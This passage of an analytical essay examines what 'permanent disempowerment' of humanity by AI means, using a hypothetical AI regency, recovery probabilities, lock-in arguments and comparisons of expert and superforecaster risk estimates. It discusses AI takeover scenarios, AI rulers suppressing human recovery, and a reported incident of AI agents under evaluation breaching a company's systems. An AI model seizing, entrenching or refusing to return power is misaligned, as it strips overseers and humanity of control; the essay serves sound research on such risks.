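If the systems' design shows that they will step down, people can be confident from the start that the regency will end. If nobody can tell, people in 2100 might reasonably put the chance of it ending at 5%. Their lives in 2100 would be the same whether the systems were going to step down in 2150 or never. They would be at the systems' mercy either way, and republican philosophers such as Pettit regard that as domination even if it later ends.

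Suppose instead that humans could end the regency in 2060 by destroying every large data centre, but that this would cause a famine that killed a billion people. The loss would then be escapable, but ending it would arguably do too much harm. People who knew about 2150 would have a good reason to wait.

The regency also shows that a loss can be permanent for individuals but not for the species. Nearly everyone alive in 2050 would die before 2150 without getting their power back. The regency therefore counts as "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity" if the phrase refers to nearly every living person, but not if it refers to the species. The species reading fits Carlsmith's argument better, because the next premise concerns the whole future of civilisation.

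### Open futures and probable futures

Ord's idea of humanity's potential has a similar problem. Carlsmith pointed out that if a future counts as open whenever somebody could choose it, an AI takeover might not destroy any of that potential. In this sense, a future where Carlsmith jumps out of a window is open even though he won't jump, and so is one where AI rulers give power back tomorrow, even if they are determined to keep it.

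We could repair this by counting only the futures that humans could choose. But a loss would then destroy potential whenever humans could not escape it. The regency would destroy most of humanity's potential in 2050 and restore it in 2150, even if everyone had known from the beginning that the AI systems would leave. It is odd to describe potential as destroyed when it will be restored.

Including probability in the definition avoids this result. If the AI systems will almost certainly leave in 2150, their rule might hardly reduce the expected value of the long-term future. But bad news alone can then count as a catastrophe, as in Carlsmith's example of the smaller universe. The same problem affects permanence. Suppose historians in 2100 find an old file proving that the AI systems never intended to leave. The historians' estimate of the chance of recovery falls from 90% to 1%, although nothing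 about the systems has changed. If an existential catastrophe is a large fall in expected value, and expected value depends on what people believe, then the catastrophe happens when the historians read the file.

Carlsmith also suggests fixing a standard for the beliefs that count, such as what a forecaster would believe after thinking about the question for six months. With such a standard, the forecaster can meaningfully be 50% confident that an event is an existential catastrophe, which would mean there is an even chance of being more than 90% sure after the six months. But six months of thought wouldn't have revealed the contents of the file. To avoid blaming the historians, we need to distinguish events that lower the chance of recovery from events that reveal it was low all along. It is more natural to say that humanity lost its power for good in 2050 and found out in 2100. This description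 assumes that some chances don't depend on what anyone knows, and philosophers disagree about whether such chances exist.

### Power today and the chance of losing it for good

Sienicki and Sienicki use separate quantities for how much power people have and whether they will lose it permanently. The first, H_agency(t), is their 0-to-1 score for human influence at time t. The other is the probability that humans avoid a permanent loss of that influence, given that some hazardous process F takes place:

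Q_agency = P(not E_agency | F)

Here E_agency is the permanent loss. Humans can avoid it either by keeping their influence or by getting it back.

Halfway through the regency, H_agency is close to 0, but anyone who knows that the AI systems will leave should put Q_agency close to 1. Conversely, Q_agency may already be low while H_agency is still high if people make every important decision but are about to replace their last soldiers and officials with AI systems they can't recall.

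A low Q_agency doesn't show that a permanent loss has happened, since it is only a pessimistic forecast, and neither does a failure to recover by some date. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, an assessment that measures whether humans have recovered by a certain year should report only that, which makes forecasts of permanent loss hard to settle. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why the realistic routes to recovery would stay closed.

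They also warn against judging a safeguard only by the chance of recovery after a loss. Suppose the world has a 10% chance of a loss that humans later reverse and a 1% chance of a permanent one. If a loss occurs, humans have about a 91% chance of recovering. A new safeguard cuts the chance of a reversible loss to 1% and the chance of a permanent loss to 0.5%. This halves the risk of a permanent loss, but the chance of recovering from a loss falls to two thirds because the risk of a reversible loss has fallen even more.

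### Official definitions of losing control

Some definitions of "loss of control" include a condition about getting control back. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines it as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes and adopts this definition.

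This groups a loss that is too costly to end with one that is impossible to end. The difference matters in an emergency because responders have to decide whether to attempt an extremely costly recovery, but can only limit the damage if recovery is impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* therefore bases its classification of incidents on this distinction. It also notes that an irreversible loss of control need not lead to extinction and could vary a good deal in severity.

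A temporary loss of control can meet the definition. If nobody controls the AI systems that run the regency, and no human effort could remove them, the regency counts as a loss of control from its first day, even if the systems always meant to leave.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires instead that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Whether a path is clear depends partly on what people know. The AI systems might have a flaw, not yet noticed, that would let people regain control, and a plan that looked promising might fail.

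A definition from the United Nations does not require a loss of control to be permanent. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes loss of control as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, so a loss that lasts an afternoon can qualify. A forecaster who switched from this definition to the Safety Report's could therefore give a much lower probability without becoming more optimistic. The panel, which the General Assembly set up, gave its definition in September 2026 when it assessed an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It warned that people's success in stopping the incident did not guarantee that they would keep control of more capable systems, but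 it did not predict a severe loss of control.

### The arithmetic of recovery

Suppose humans have lost power and have a 1% chance of recovering it in each century that they remain without it. The chance that they are still without power is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, after 100 centuries and about 0.004% after 1,000. Recovery is nearly certain eventually, even though it would seem hopeless to almost anyone living through one of these centuries.

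Now suppose the chance starts at 10% and halves every century. In the first century, these humans are ten times as likely to recover as the others. But if they fail early, they have probably failed for good:

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

So humans never recover in about 81% of such worlds. Whether a loss is likely to be permanent depends more on whether the chance of recovery keeps shrinking than on how small it is at first.

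To state this generally, let p₁ be the chance of recovery in the first century, p₂ the chance in the second if humans haven't recovered in the first, and so on. The chance of no recovery in n centuries is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of these chances is below one, the probability that humans never recover is above zero if and only if the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite.

For any chance p, 1 − p is at most e^(−p), so the product above is at most e^(−(p₁ + … + pₙ)). If the sum grows without limit, the product goes to zero, and recovery is certain in the long run. If the sum is finite, then after some century the remaining chances add up to less than one. The probability of recovering after that century is at most that total, so humans who haven't recovered by then might never do so.

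The chances have to fall towards zero fast enough for their sum to stay finite. If the chance is 10% in the first century, half of 10% in the second, a third of 10% in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit, though very slowly.

| Chance of recovery | Still no recovery after 100 centuries | After 1,000 centuries | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every century | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 10% divided by the number of the century | 59% | 47% | 0% |
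| 10%, halving every century | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The last column assumes unlimited time, which no civilisation has. In practice, "never" means not before the stars burn out or something else ends civilisation. A loss can therefore be permanent even if the chance of recovery per century stays constant, as long as that chance is small enough. AI rule would have an even chance of lasting a million years if the chance of recovery were about 1 in 14,000 per century, and a trillion years if it were about 1 in 14 billion.

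Humans might also go extinct before they recover. If they have a 1% chance of recovering and a 1% chance of going extinct each century, they never recover in half of possible worlds. This is consistent with the general condition, because the chance of recovery stays at 1% only in worlds where humans survive. The average chance across all worlds where humans haven't recovered falls as they go extinct in more of them.

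People living under AI rule wouldn't know which of these situations they were in. A long failure to recover would be evidence of permanence, but the evidence could build too slowly to be of much use. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that recovery is impossible and an 80% chance that it has a 1% probability each century. After one century without recovery, they should raise the 20% to only 20.2%. After 100 centuries it should be 41%, and after 1,000 it should be over 99.9%.

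### What could make recovery less and less likely

Most disasters become easier to recover from with time, but a seizure of power by AI systems might not, because the systems could actively prevent recovery. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't act to stop the cleanup. AI systems could also learn from each failed rebellion how to prevent the next.

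*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make such rule last for millions of years or more. It claims that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values or goals perfectly, far into the future, and to build institutions that would, with high probability, competently pursue those goals for at least millions of years and plausibly for trillions. These claims leave open whether people or AI systems would choose to build such institutions.

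Preserving a text exactly is relatively easy. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of every symbol, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of changing in a given year, and corrects any copy that disagrees with the majority. The chance of losing the original symbol that year is about 3 in a million. With 11 copies, it is less than 1 in a thousand trillion. Adding copies can reduce the chance of an error faster than adding years increases it.

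Preserving a text's meaning is harder than preserving its words. Americans can still read their 1787 constitution, but judges have changed how they interpret many of its provisions. AI could help by preserving the interpreter as well as the text. An institution could store a copy of the AI system that first applied its rules and restart it whenever a question arose, even two thousand years later, when any human founders would be long dead.

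One definition in *What is lock-in?* counts a feature of the world as locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. Riedel instead defines lock-in by a mechanism, in which a single AI decision-maker has authority over everyone else and its values don't change. Neither definition mentions human disempowerment. Humans could lock in their own rule, or a ban on slavery, and keep all their power to decide other things.

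Even without such an institution, AI could remove some of the usual ways in which regimes end, such as the death of the ruler. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until his death in 1975, and Spaniards voted in a free election less than two years later. An AI ruler needn't die of old age. But a ruler's death only gives other people an opportunity to end the regime, and they have to act on it. The Kim family's rule of North Korea has survived the deaths of two leaders.

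*Soldiers and workers* have also ended regimes by refusing to cooperate. In Portugal in 1974, army officers overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted nearly half a century. In August 1991, coup leaders sent tanks into Moscow, but troops did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. A ruler with an army of AI systems doesn't face this danger from humans. This is probably the most important change, because it affects every generation in the same way.

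People might also lose the *skills* they would need to govern. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts a model of technological lock-in by the economist W. Brian Arthur, in which a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. In the new version, the benefit of delegating to AI is

U = P(n)/C + rn

Here n is the number of people who delegate, P(n) is the quality of the results, C is the effort involved and r is the advantage of doing what others do. Quality falls as n rises, because errors spread unnoticed and people become worse at judging results. Suppose people working alone get the right answer 90% of the time for three units of effort, a benefit of 0.9/3, or 0.3. Those who delegate get it right only 60% of the time but use one unit of effort, so their benefit is 0.6 even if r is zero. Each person would keep delegating, although they all get worse answers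 than before.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* applies a similar idea to governments. Repeated crises pull experts away from long-term planning until a government can no longer do it. In the paper's simulations, human capacity decays past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years without countermeasures, and in 25 to 35 years with some standard ones. The paper calls the result irreversible, but says an institution could in theory rebuild its expertise. Recovery is infeasible because a rational institution wouldn't fund it while AI systems and the latest emergency competed for the same money. The loss is therefore too costly to end, but not inescapable. The thresholds come from the model's assumptions, and nobody has observed a government crossing one.

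Lost skills alone therefore seem unlikely to make a loss permanent. Humans once learned to farm, build and govern without teachers, and their descendants could learn again if AI systems let them. Relearning would also be less of a hardship if they had prepared for it. Sienicki and Sienicki mention independent backup systems, experienced staff and tested procedures for doing without AI. The danger is greatest when people can't survive the years it takes to relearn, for example because nobody can run the water supply without AI.

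*Changed values* could end attempts to regain control. People who have grown up under AI rule might regard human government as dangerous, much as people today regard a return to absolute monarchy. The loss could then last forever, even if the AI systems would have given up power if asked.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) studies a way this could begin. AI systems learn from what people write, and people learn from AI systems, so each can reinforce the other's mistakes. In the paper's mathematical model, this loop can lead a whole population to confidently hold a false belief if people trust the AI too much. In simulations, ideas and values became less varied before the lock-in was complete. The paper also reports that the variety of concepts in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, fell when developers released new versions of the models, which partly supports the hypothesis.

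That does not show that human values could stay fixed for thousands of years. Eliminating every wish for recovery would be extremely difficult. In a population of ten billion, a view held by one person in a million still has 10,000 supporters. But AI rulers would only need to keep dissidents too few to threaten their control, and they could tolerate quite a large number if humans had no soldiers or strikes to rely on.

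### Regimes that fell

History offers some reason to hope that a loss would not be permanent. The Nazi Reich, which its leaders promised would last a thousand years, lasted twelve, and the Soviet Union lasted about 69. Pharaohs ruled Egypt for most of three thousand years, but the state repeatedly broke apart and foreign dynasties took over. No government has lasted anywhere near the millions of years that Finnveden and colleagues have in mind, though states have existed for only about five thousand.

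However, this record is a poor guide to how often humans would recover power from AI. All the governments in it had mortal rulers and human soldiers. Many also fell to outsiders, such as the Allied armies that defeated Nazi Germany or the Tanzanian troops who drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979. A government of the whole world would have no foreign enemies.

A regime can also fall without the people it ruled regaining power. Russians overthrew the Tsar early in 1917 and were living under the Bolsheviks by the end of the year. AI rulers could likewise fall repeatedly to other AI systems while humans stayed powerless.

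People have a better record of correcting their mistakes before they lose power than after. Carlsmith expects that serious AI failures could lead to product recalls, new laws and international bans. After nuclear accidents, countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power, and people have so far refrained from cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons. These corrections might fail if AI improved too quickly, if safer systems were less competitive, or if dangerous ones behaved well until it was too late. They also make a loss of power less likely but no easier to reverse, because the courts, regulators and voters that respond to failures would have lost their power too.

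### Objections to stable lock-in

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in, but he later listed lock-in among the weakest points of his argument. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he called his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Some informal notes by Riedel supported that treatment, but no detailed technical report did. *AGI and lock-in*, which Riedel co-wrote, has since made a fuller case, but several difficulties remain.

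To last a trillion years, an institution has to survive everything that happens in that time. It can spread copies of itself among many stars, so that no single disaster destroys them all. But copies that are light years apart can't communicate quickly, so one that went wrong could have centuries to arm itself before the others found out.

AI rulers might also be unable to pass on their goals. If AI systems take power because humans failed to give them the right goals, that failure would be evidence that giving an AI the right goals is hard. An AI ruler could avoid the problem by copying itself exactly instead of building a successor. But an exact copy would be no more capable than the original, and a ruler with rivals may have to improve to stay in power. A ruler without rivals has less need to improve, which is presumably why Riedel's definition of lock-in assumes a single authority.

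Disempowerment could be permanent even if, as these objections suggest, no single set of values could govern the world for ever. AI rulers could change their goals, split into factions and replace one another every few centuries without returning power to humans. If these upheavals never stopped, and each gave humans the same small chance of regaining power, humans would eventually regain it. But if humans mattered less to the outcome each time, their chances could shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, and they might never regain power even if the upheavals continued for ever.

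## How the definition changes probability estimates and disagreements

The probability of disempowerment depends on which losses of power the word covers. Suppose a forecaster, Dana, thinks AI could lead to any one of four mutually exclusive bad outcomes.

| Outcome | Dana's probability |
|---|---|
| Humans go extinct | 2% |
| AI systems rule permanently over surviving humans | 5% |
| A few people use AI to rule permanently over everyone else | 6% |
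| Humans suffer a serious loss of power, but it is partial or they later reverse it | 10% |

Dana's probability of "doom" is 2% if the word means only extinction, 7% if it also includes permanent AI rule, 13% if it also includes permanent rule by a few people, and 23% if it includes any serious loss. The highest estimate is more than eleven times the lowest, although Dana's beliefs are the same.

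Each of these definitions includes everything in the one before, but real definitions often don't nest this way. Someone who keeps extinction separate from disempowerment, as Bales does, would leave out the 2% and get 5%, 11% or 21%.

Two people can also give the same probability while believing different things. Dana and another forecaster, Omar, both put the chance of "extinction or permanent AI rule" at 7%, but Omar assigns all of it to extinction and none to permanent AI rule over survivors. He therefore has much more reason than Dana to invest in refuges that would keep a few thousand people alive.

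### Takeover, mass death and an irreversibly worse future

Paul Christiano, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, has given separate figures for several outcomes. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces the list, which dates from 2023:

| Outcome | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by smarter systems that AI builds later |
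| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% other extinction, 15% other ways |

"Powerful AI" here means AI that makes human labour obsolete. The "other ways" include humanity driving itself crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. Christiano stressed that all the figures were rough, and that the same estimate might be 33% one day and 66% the next.

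The totals for takeover and mass death overlap by 11 points, so the chance of at least one is 22 + 20 − 11 = 31%. In about half of the takeovers, most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives. Someone looking for Christiano's probability of "doom" could therefore pick 20%, 22%, 31% or 46%.

On a podcast the same year, Christiano mentioned "a 10-20 percent chance of AI takeover", with many or most humans dead. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* quoted this accurately, but its headline gave only the top of the range and replaced "takeover" with "apocalypse".

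A comment on Christiano's list points out that some futures are neither good nor irreversibly bad. For example, an immortal dictator might rule for a thousand years and then give humanity another chance at utopia. The commenter thinks that whether such a dictatorship would be irreversible depends on the dictator's psychology. Christiano's 46% excludes any dictatorship that ends, however long it lasts, while Dana would include it in the 10%.

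Collections of estimates from different people are even harder to interpret. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) introduces a list on Wikipedia as estimates of the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI, but a footnote quotes Wikipedia's definition as the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes". Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is listed at 50%, and a reader can't tell from this which of the two he meant. According to a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, most such estimates aren't directly comparable. For example, Carlsmith's covers one kind of scenario before 2070, while Ord's covers the next hundred years.

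Some recent forecasters separate takeover from extinction. In 2026, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with a colleague, Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill around half of all living people in expectation. These figures imply roughly a 9% chance of a takeover within ten years that leads to extinction, and a 26% chance of one that some humans survive. Greenblatt counts only extinction within 300 years of the takeover, and excludes cases where humans make an informed choice to die out.

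Others still combine the two. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, which doesn't show how much of the risk they assigned to each. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a reply to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, separates the possible causes but still combines extinction with disempowerment. It gives a 2.6% chance of misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone", and considers separately the chance that AI will be *used* to bring this about.

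### Carlsmith's premises and other people's figures

Carlsmith's 2021 estimate is the product of the probabilities of the six premises. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters about the same premises. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records, mostly on questions that resolve within months. Carlsmith compared the figures in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*:

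| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build the relevant AI systems | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
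| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of all six | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Without the last premise, Carlsmith's figures give a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. Neither figure includes scenarios where AI gives power to the wrong humans, so Dana's 6% for rule by a few people would be added to either one. The original estimate was also sensitive to the probabilities assigned to the premises, ranging from about 0.1% to 40% when Carlsmith tried low and high values.

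The product of Carlsmith's premise probabilities is about 25 times the superforecasters'. The disempowerment premise accounts for a factor of eight, the trillion-dollar premise for a factor of 2.6, and the final premise for a factor of 2.4. The first three premises narrow the gap, since the superforecasters gave them about twice the combined probability that Carlsmith did.

Carlsmith considers the final premise largely a matter of philosophy and ethics, so is less inclined to defer to forecasters about it. But if the superforecasters had adopted Carlsmith's 95%, the product of their estimates would have risen only from 0.2% to 0.5%. Most of the gap comes from the two premises before it. Those premises look more factual, but forecasters still have to decide how much power people would have to lose. We therefore can't tell how much of the factor of eight comes from different expectations and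 how much from different thresholds.

The superforecasters gave the whole argument a 1% probability when they estimated it directly, five times the product of their separate answers. Part of the gap may arise because multiplying the group's median answers can give a different result from multiplying each person's answers and then taking the median. They also gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together, those two answers imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe by 2200.

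Carlsmith's employer had also asked academics and AI researchers to review the argument, and their answers show more clearly which disagreements are about facts and which are about values. Daniel Kokotajlo gave the premise that disempowerment would happen 95%, and Thorstad gave it 0.5%, but both gave 98% to the final premise, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the final premise only 50%, because he thought the AI systems' values would probably be only subtly wrong and might even be better than ours. Christian Tarsney gave it 80%, and thought that humans in such a scenario might have been wrong to withhold power from the AI systems.

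Another reviewer, Eli Lifland, gave a 30% probability to Carlsmith's kind of catastrophe but 35–40% to any existential catastrophe in which AI plays a part. Like Dana's 7% and 13%, Lifland's two estimates reflect the same beliefs applied to different definitions.

### A narrower question with a higher answer

Small changes in wording can affect answers even when they shouldn't. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from the autumn of 2023. Some of the questions concerned the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The organisers randomly gave each researcher one of three versions:

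| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The first version covers any loss of human power caused by AI advances, including a dictator disempowering everyone with AI systems that work perfectly. The second covers only losses that happen because humans can't control advanced AI, so its probability should be no higher than the first's. Yet the second version had the higher median answer.

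Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the two means are about 2.7 standard errors apart and a smaller survey in 2022 also found medians of 5% and 10%. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer statement that the story implies, and mentioning a failure of control may have brought a particular story to mind. The median also exaggerates the effect, because people favor round numbers and few popular answers lie between 5% and 10%.

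Grace and colleagues mention a much larger effect from another study. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were far lower when the question included example odds of unlikely events. In a discussion of another survey, *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, one participant changed their answer to 4% after reading a note clarifying the question.

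The phrase about extinction or disempowerment doesn't show what worried the AI researchers. The words "similarly permanent and severe" seem to exclude Dana's partial and recoverable losses. Dana could answer either 7% or 13%, depending on whether permanent rule by a few people disempowers "the human species".

The survey also asked researchers how good or bad the long-run effect would be if machines outperformed humans at every task. On average, they gave 9% to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, which is puzzling because it is well below the 16.2% for extinction or severe disempowerment. Perhaps some researchers don't think severe disempowerment would be extremely bad, or they may have answered differently because this question required them to divide 100% among five kinds of outcome. Grace and colleagues emphasise that the medians were similar, and suggest that most of the "extremely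 bad" answers refer to extinction or comparable disempowerment.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the first version of the question for an audience at Harvard. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5% and the median fell in the 40–60% range. The paper attributes the gap largely to who chose to attend, but also to other differences, including an added parenthesis about AI development continuing "unimpeded" and two years of rapid progress in AI. Wording is therefore only one source of disagreement, since different people can give very different answers to almost the same question.

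### Widening the outcome and the horizon

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the results for all causes combined. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, six times the median superforecaster's 1%. But for a catastrophe, which the organisers defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the median expert's estimate was 20%, only about twice the median superforecaster's 9%.

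In 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of discussion. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, describe how their median answers varied with the question:

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
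| More than 60% of humans die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes people very unhappy within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The discussion had little effect on the estimates, which started at 25% for the concerned group and 0.10% for the sceptics. Changing the question had a much larger effect, moving the sceptics' estimate from 0.12% to 30%.

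The third question covers more outcomes than the first and a much longer period, so we can't say how much each change contributed. The second question helps somewhat, because it broadens the outcome but keeps the date. Between the first and second questions, the concerned group's answer goes from about 170 times the sceptics' to 32 times, but the gap grows from 20 to 31 percentage points. Whether the broader outcome brought the groups closer therefore depends on the measure, though in the last row they are closer on both.

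A longer period seems to matter. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. But the sceptics expected the danger to be spread fairly evenly over a thousand years, while the concerned group expected most of it this century.

None of these outcomes includes a happy population living under permanent AI rule. Greenblatt raised this in a comment on the study. He estimated that its definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of those he expected from AI takeover. In most of these takeovers, he expects the economy to grow enormously and the AI systems to keep some humans alive. The concerned participants seem to have expected more deaths than he did, judging by their 32% in the second row.

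In a more direct question about power, Rosenberg and colleagues asked when, if ever, participants would agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future, and that its power over humans matched or exceeded the power humans held over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Greenblatt wondered whether the question covered cases where people defer to AI advisers that really represent their interests. Rosenberg accepted that it allowed for good outcomes of this kind and was ambiguous about humans merging with AI. The two dates are therefore forecasts of relative power, not of when things would go badly.

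### A forecast that no date can settle

A forecast of permanent disempowerment makes two claims, that humans will lose power and that they will never get it back. A recovery would refute the second claim, but we can't confirm it by waiting, because even if the loss had lasted until 2150 or the year 3000, humans could still recover later.

It helps to write the two claims separately:

P(permanent loss by 2100) = P(loss by 2100) × P(no recovery, given the loss)

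Suppose two forecasters both see a 10% chance that humans lose control by 2100, but one thinks 90% of such losses would be permanent and the other thinks 10% would be. Their estimates of permanent loss are then 9% and 1%. Events up to 2100 can show whether a loss occurs, but not which forecaster was right about the chance of recovery.

Rosenberg and colleagues defined "unrecoverable" to mean that the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This removes the ambiguity, but the forecast is still impossible to check. The institute had wanted a definition closer to Ord's, but found no satisfactory way to decide whether a dystopia was unrecoverable or whether humanity's potential had been destroyed.

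Forecasters therefore use observable substitutes. The simplest is the number of deaths, but humanity could recover after 60% of people died, and it might lose all influence without anyone dying.

Greenblatt suggested another option, which is to ask whether AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. This test of the ability to harm resembles Pettit's idea of domination, and it can be answered without waiting a million years. But experts would have to judge what the systems could do, and might disagree. A benevolent superintelligence would also meet the condition, so Greenblatt added that people must either not have intended these systems as their successors, or have intended successors but got badly misaligned ones. Greenblatt admits that the question is no longer simple with this addition.

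*Early warning signs* can settle forecasts much sooner. One of the best questions the concerned and sceptical participants found was whether METR, which evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But on average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of their disagreement was about what would happen later.

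The tournament also rewarded participants for predicting other people's forecasts on questions that wouldn't resolve for decades. This encourages participants to think carefully about what others would conclude from the evidence, but a whole field can make the same mistake.

Accuracy on short-term questions has so far given little reason to trust one group's long-term forecasts over another's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero, so good short-term forecasters were no more likely than others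 to be pessimists or optimists about the century as a whole.

### A test for disputes about words

Some disagreements would disappear if both sides defined their terms. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a way to identify them. The two sides stop using the disputed word and try to state their disagreement without it. If they find a claim from their original dispute that one accepts and the other rejects, they disagree about more than the word. If they can't find one, the dispute was probably only about the word. Chalmers allows for exceptions, because some concepts may be too basic to express in other terms.

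Chalmers takes an example from William James in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that it always faces him from the far side. The man goes around the squirrel in the sense that he passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but not in the sense that he gets behind it. Once people distinguish these two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

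Disputes about disempowerment are rarely this empty, but the test can show what they are about.

### Whether misaligned AI would kill people or rule them

Yudkowsky and Soares think building superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Greenblatt thinks a takeover would leave some people alive more often than not. If we drop the terms "doom", "disempowerment" and "existential catastrophe", they still have a factual disagreement about whether AI systems that took control would leave any humans alive.

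Greenblatt gives several reasons why AI systems that took control might let humans live. The systems might care about humans very slightly, and a billionth of the resources they controlled could support a huge human population. Or they might need human allies at first and avoid a massacre that would offend those allies, and later be so powerful that a massacre would gain them nothing. Some systems might keep humans alive for unpleasant reasons, such as to gloat. Yudkowsky points out that people are made of atoms an AI could use, which suggests that an AI would need some positive reason to spare them.

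Many sceptics in the institute's study doubted extinction for a different reason. They thought killing every human would be difficult even for an advanced AI. Someone could accept this and still expect AI systems to kill billions of people and rule the rest.

People can also still disagree morally about how much worse extinction is than survival under AI rule. Suppose two people agree that there is a 20% chance of takeover, but one thinks 90% of takeovers would end in extinction and the other thinks 25% would. Their probabilities of extinction are 18% and 5%. If AI rule would destroy nearly all the future's value whether or not humans survived, both expect to lose about 20% of that value despite their disagreement about extinction. If survival under AI rule would preserve half the value, the first expects to lose 19% and the second 12.5%.

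Greenblatt counts every one of these takeovers as an existential catastrophe, because that term concerns humanity's long-run potential. People who care mostly about those alive today have more reason to distinguish between the takeovers.

### Whether gradual loss and takeover are the same risk

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Kulveit and colleagues' account of societal systems "each individually moving away from human influence and control" alongside a description of AI systems that deceive and overpower people. Pairing the two is reasonable if the subject is the loss of human control in general, but Kulveit and colleagues wrote about gradual disempowerment partly because it can happen without such AI systems.

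Greenblatt's examples of takeover include one that others would call gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems negotiate legal rights and eventually acquire most power and resources through peaceful work. Under Bales's definition, this is a takeover only if the systems actively seize power. Greenblatt and Bales could therefore agree on everything that happens and disagree only about whether to call it a takeover.

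A better question, which uses neither name, is how likely humans would be to lose nearly all their influence if every AI system did what its user wanted. One person might say 8%, because companies and states would still replace people to keep up with rivals. Another might say 0.5%, because obedient AI advisers would warn people in time and help them coordinate. This factual disagreement matters in practice because the second person could reasonably spend the whole safety budget on making AI systems obedient, while the first would also want to change the laws and incentives under which people use them.

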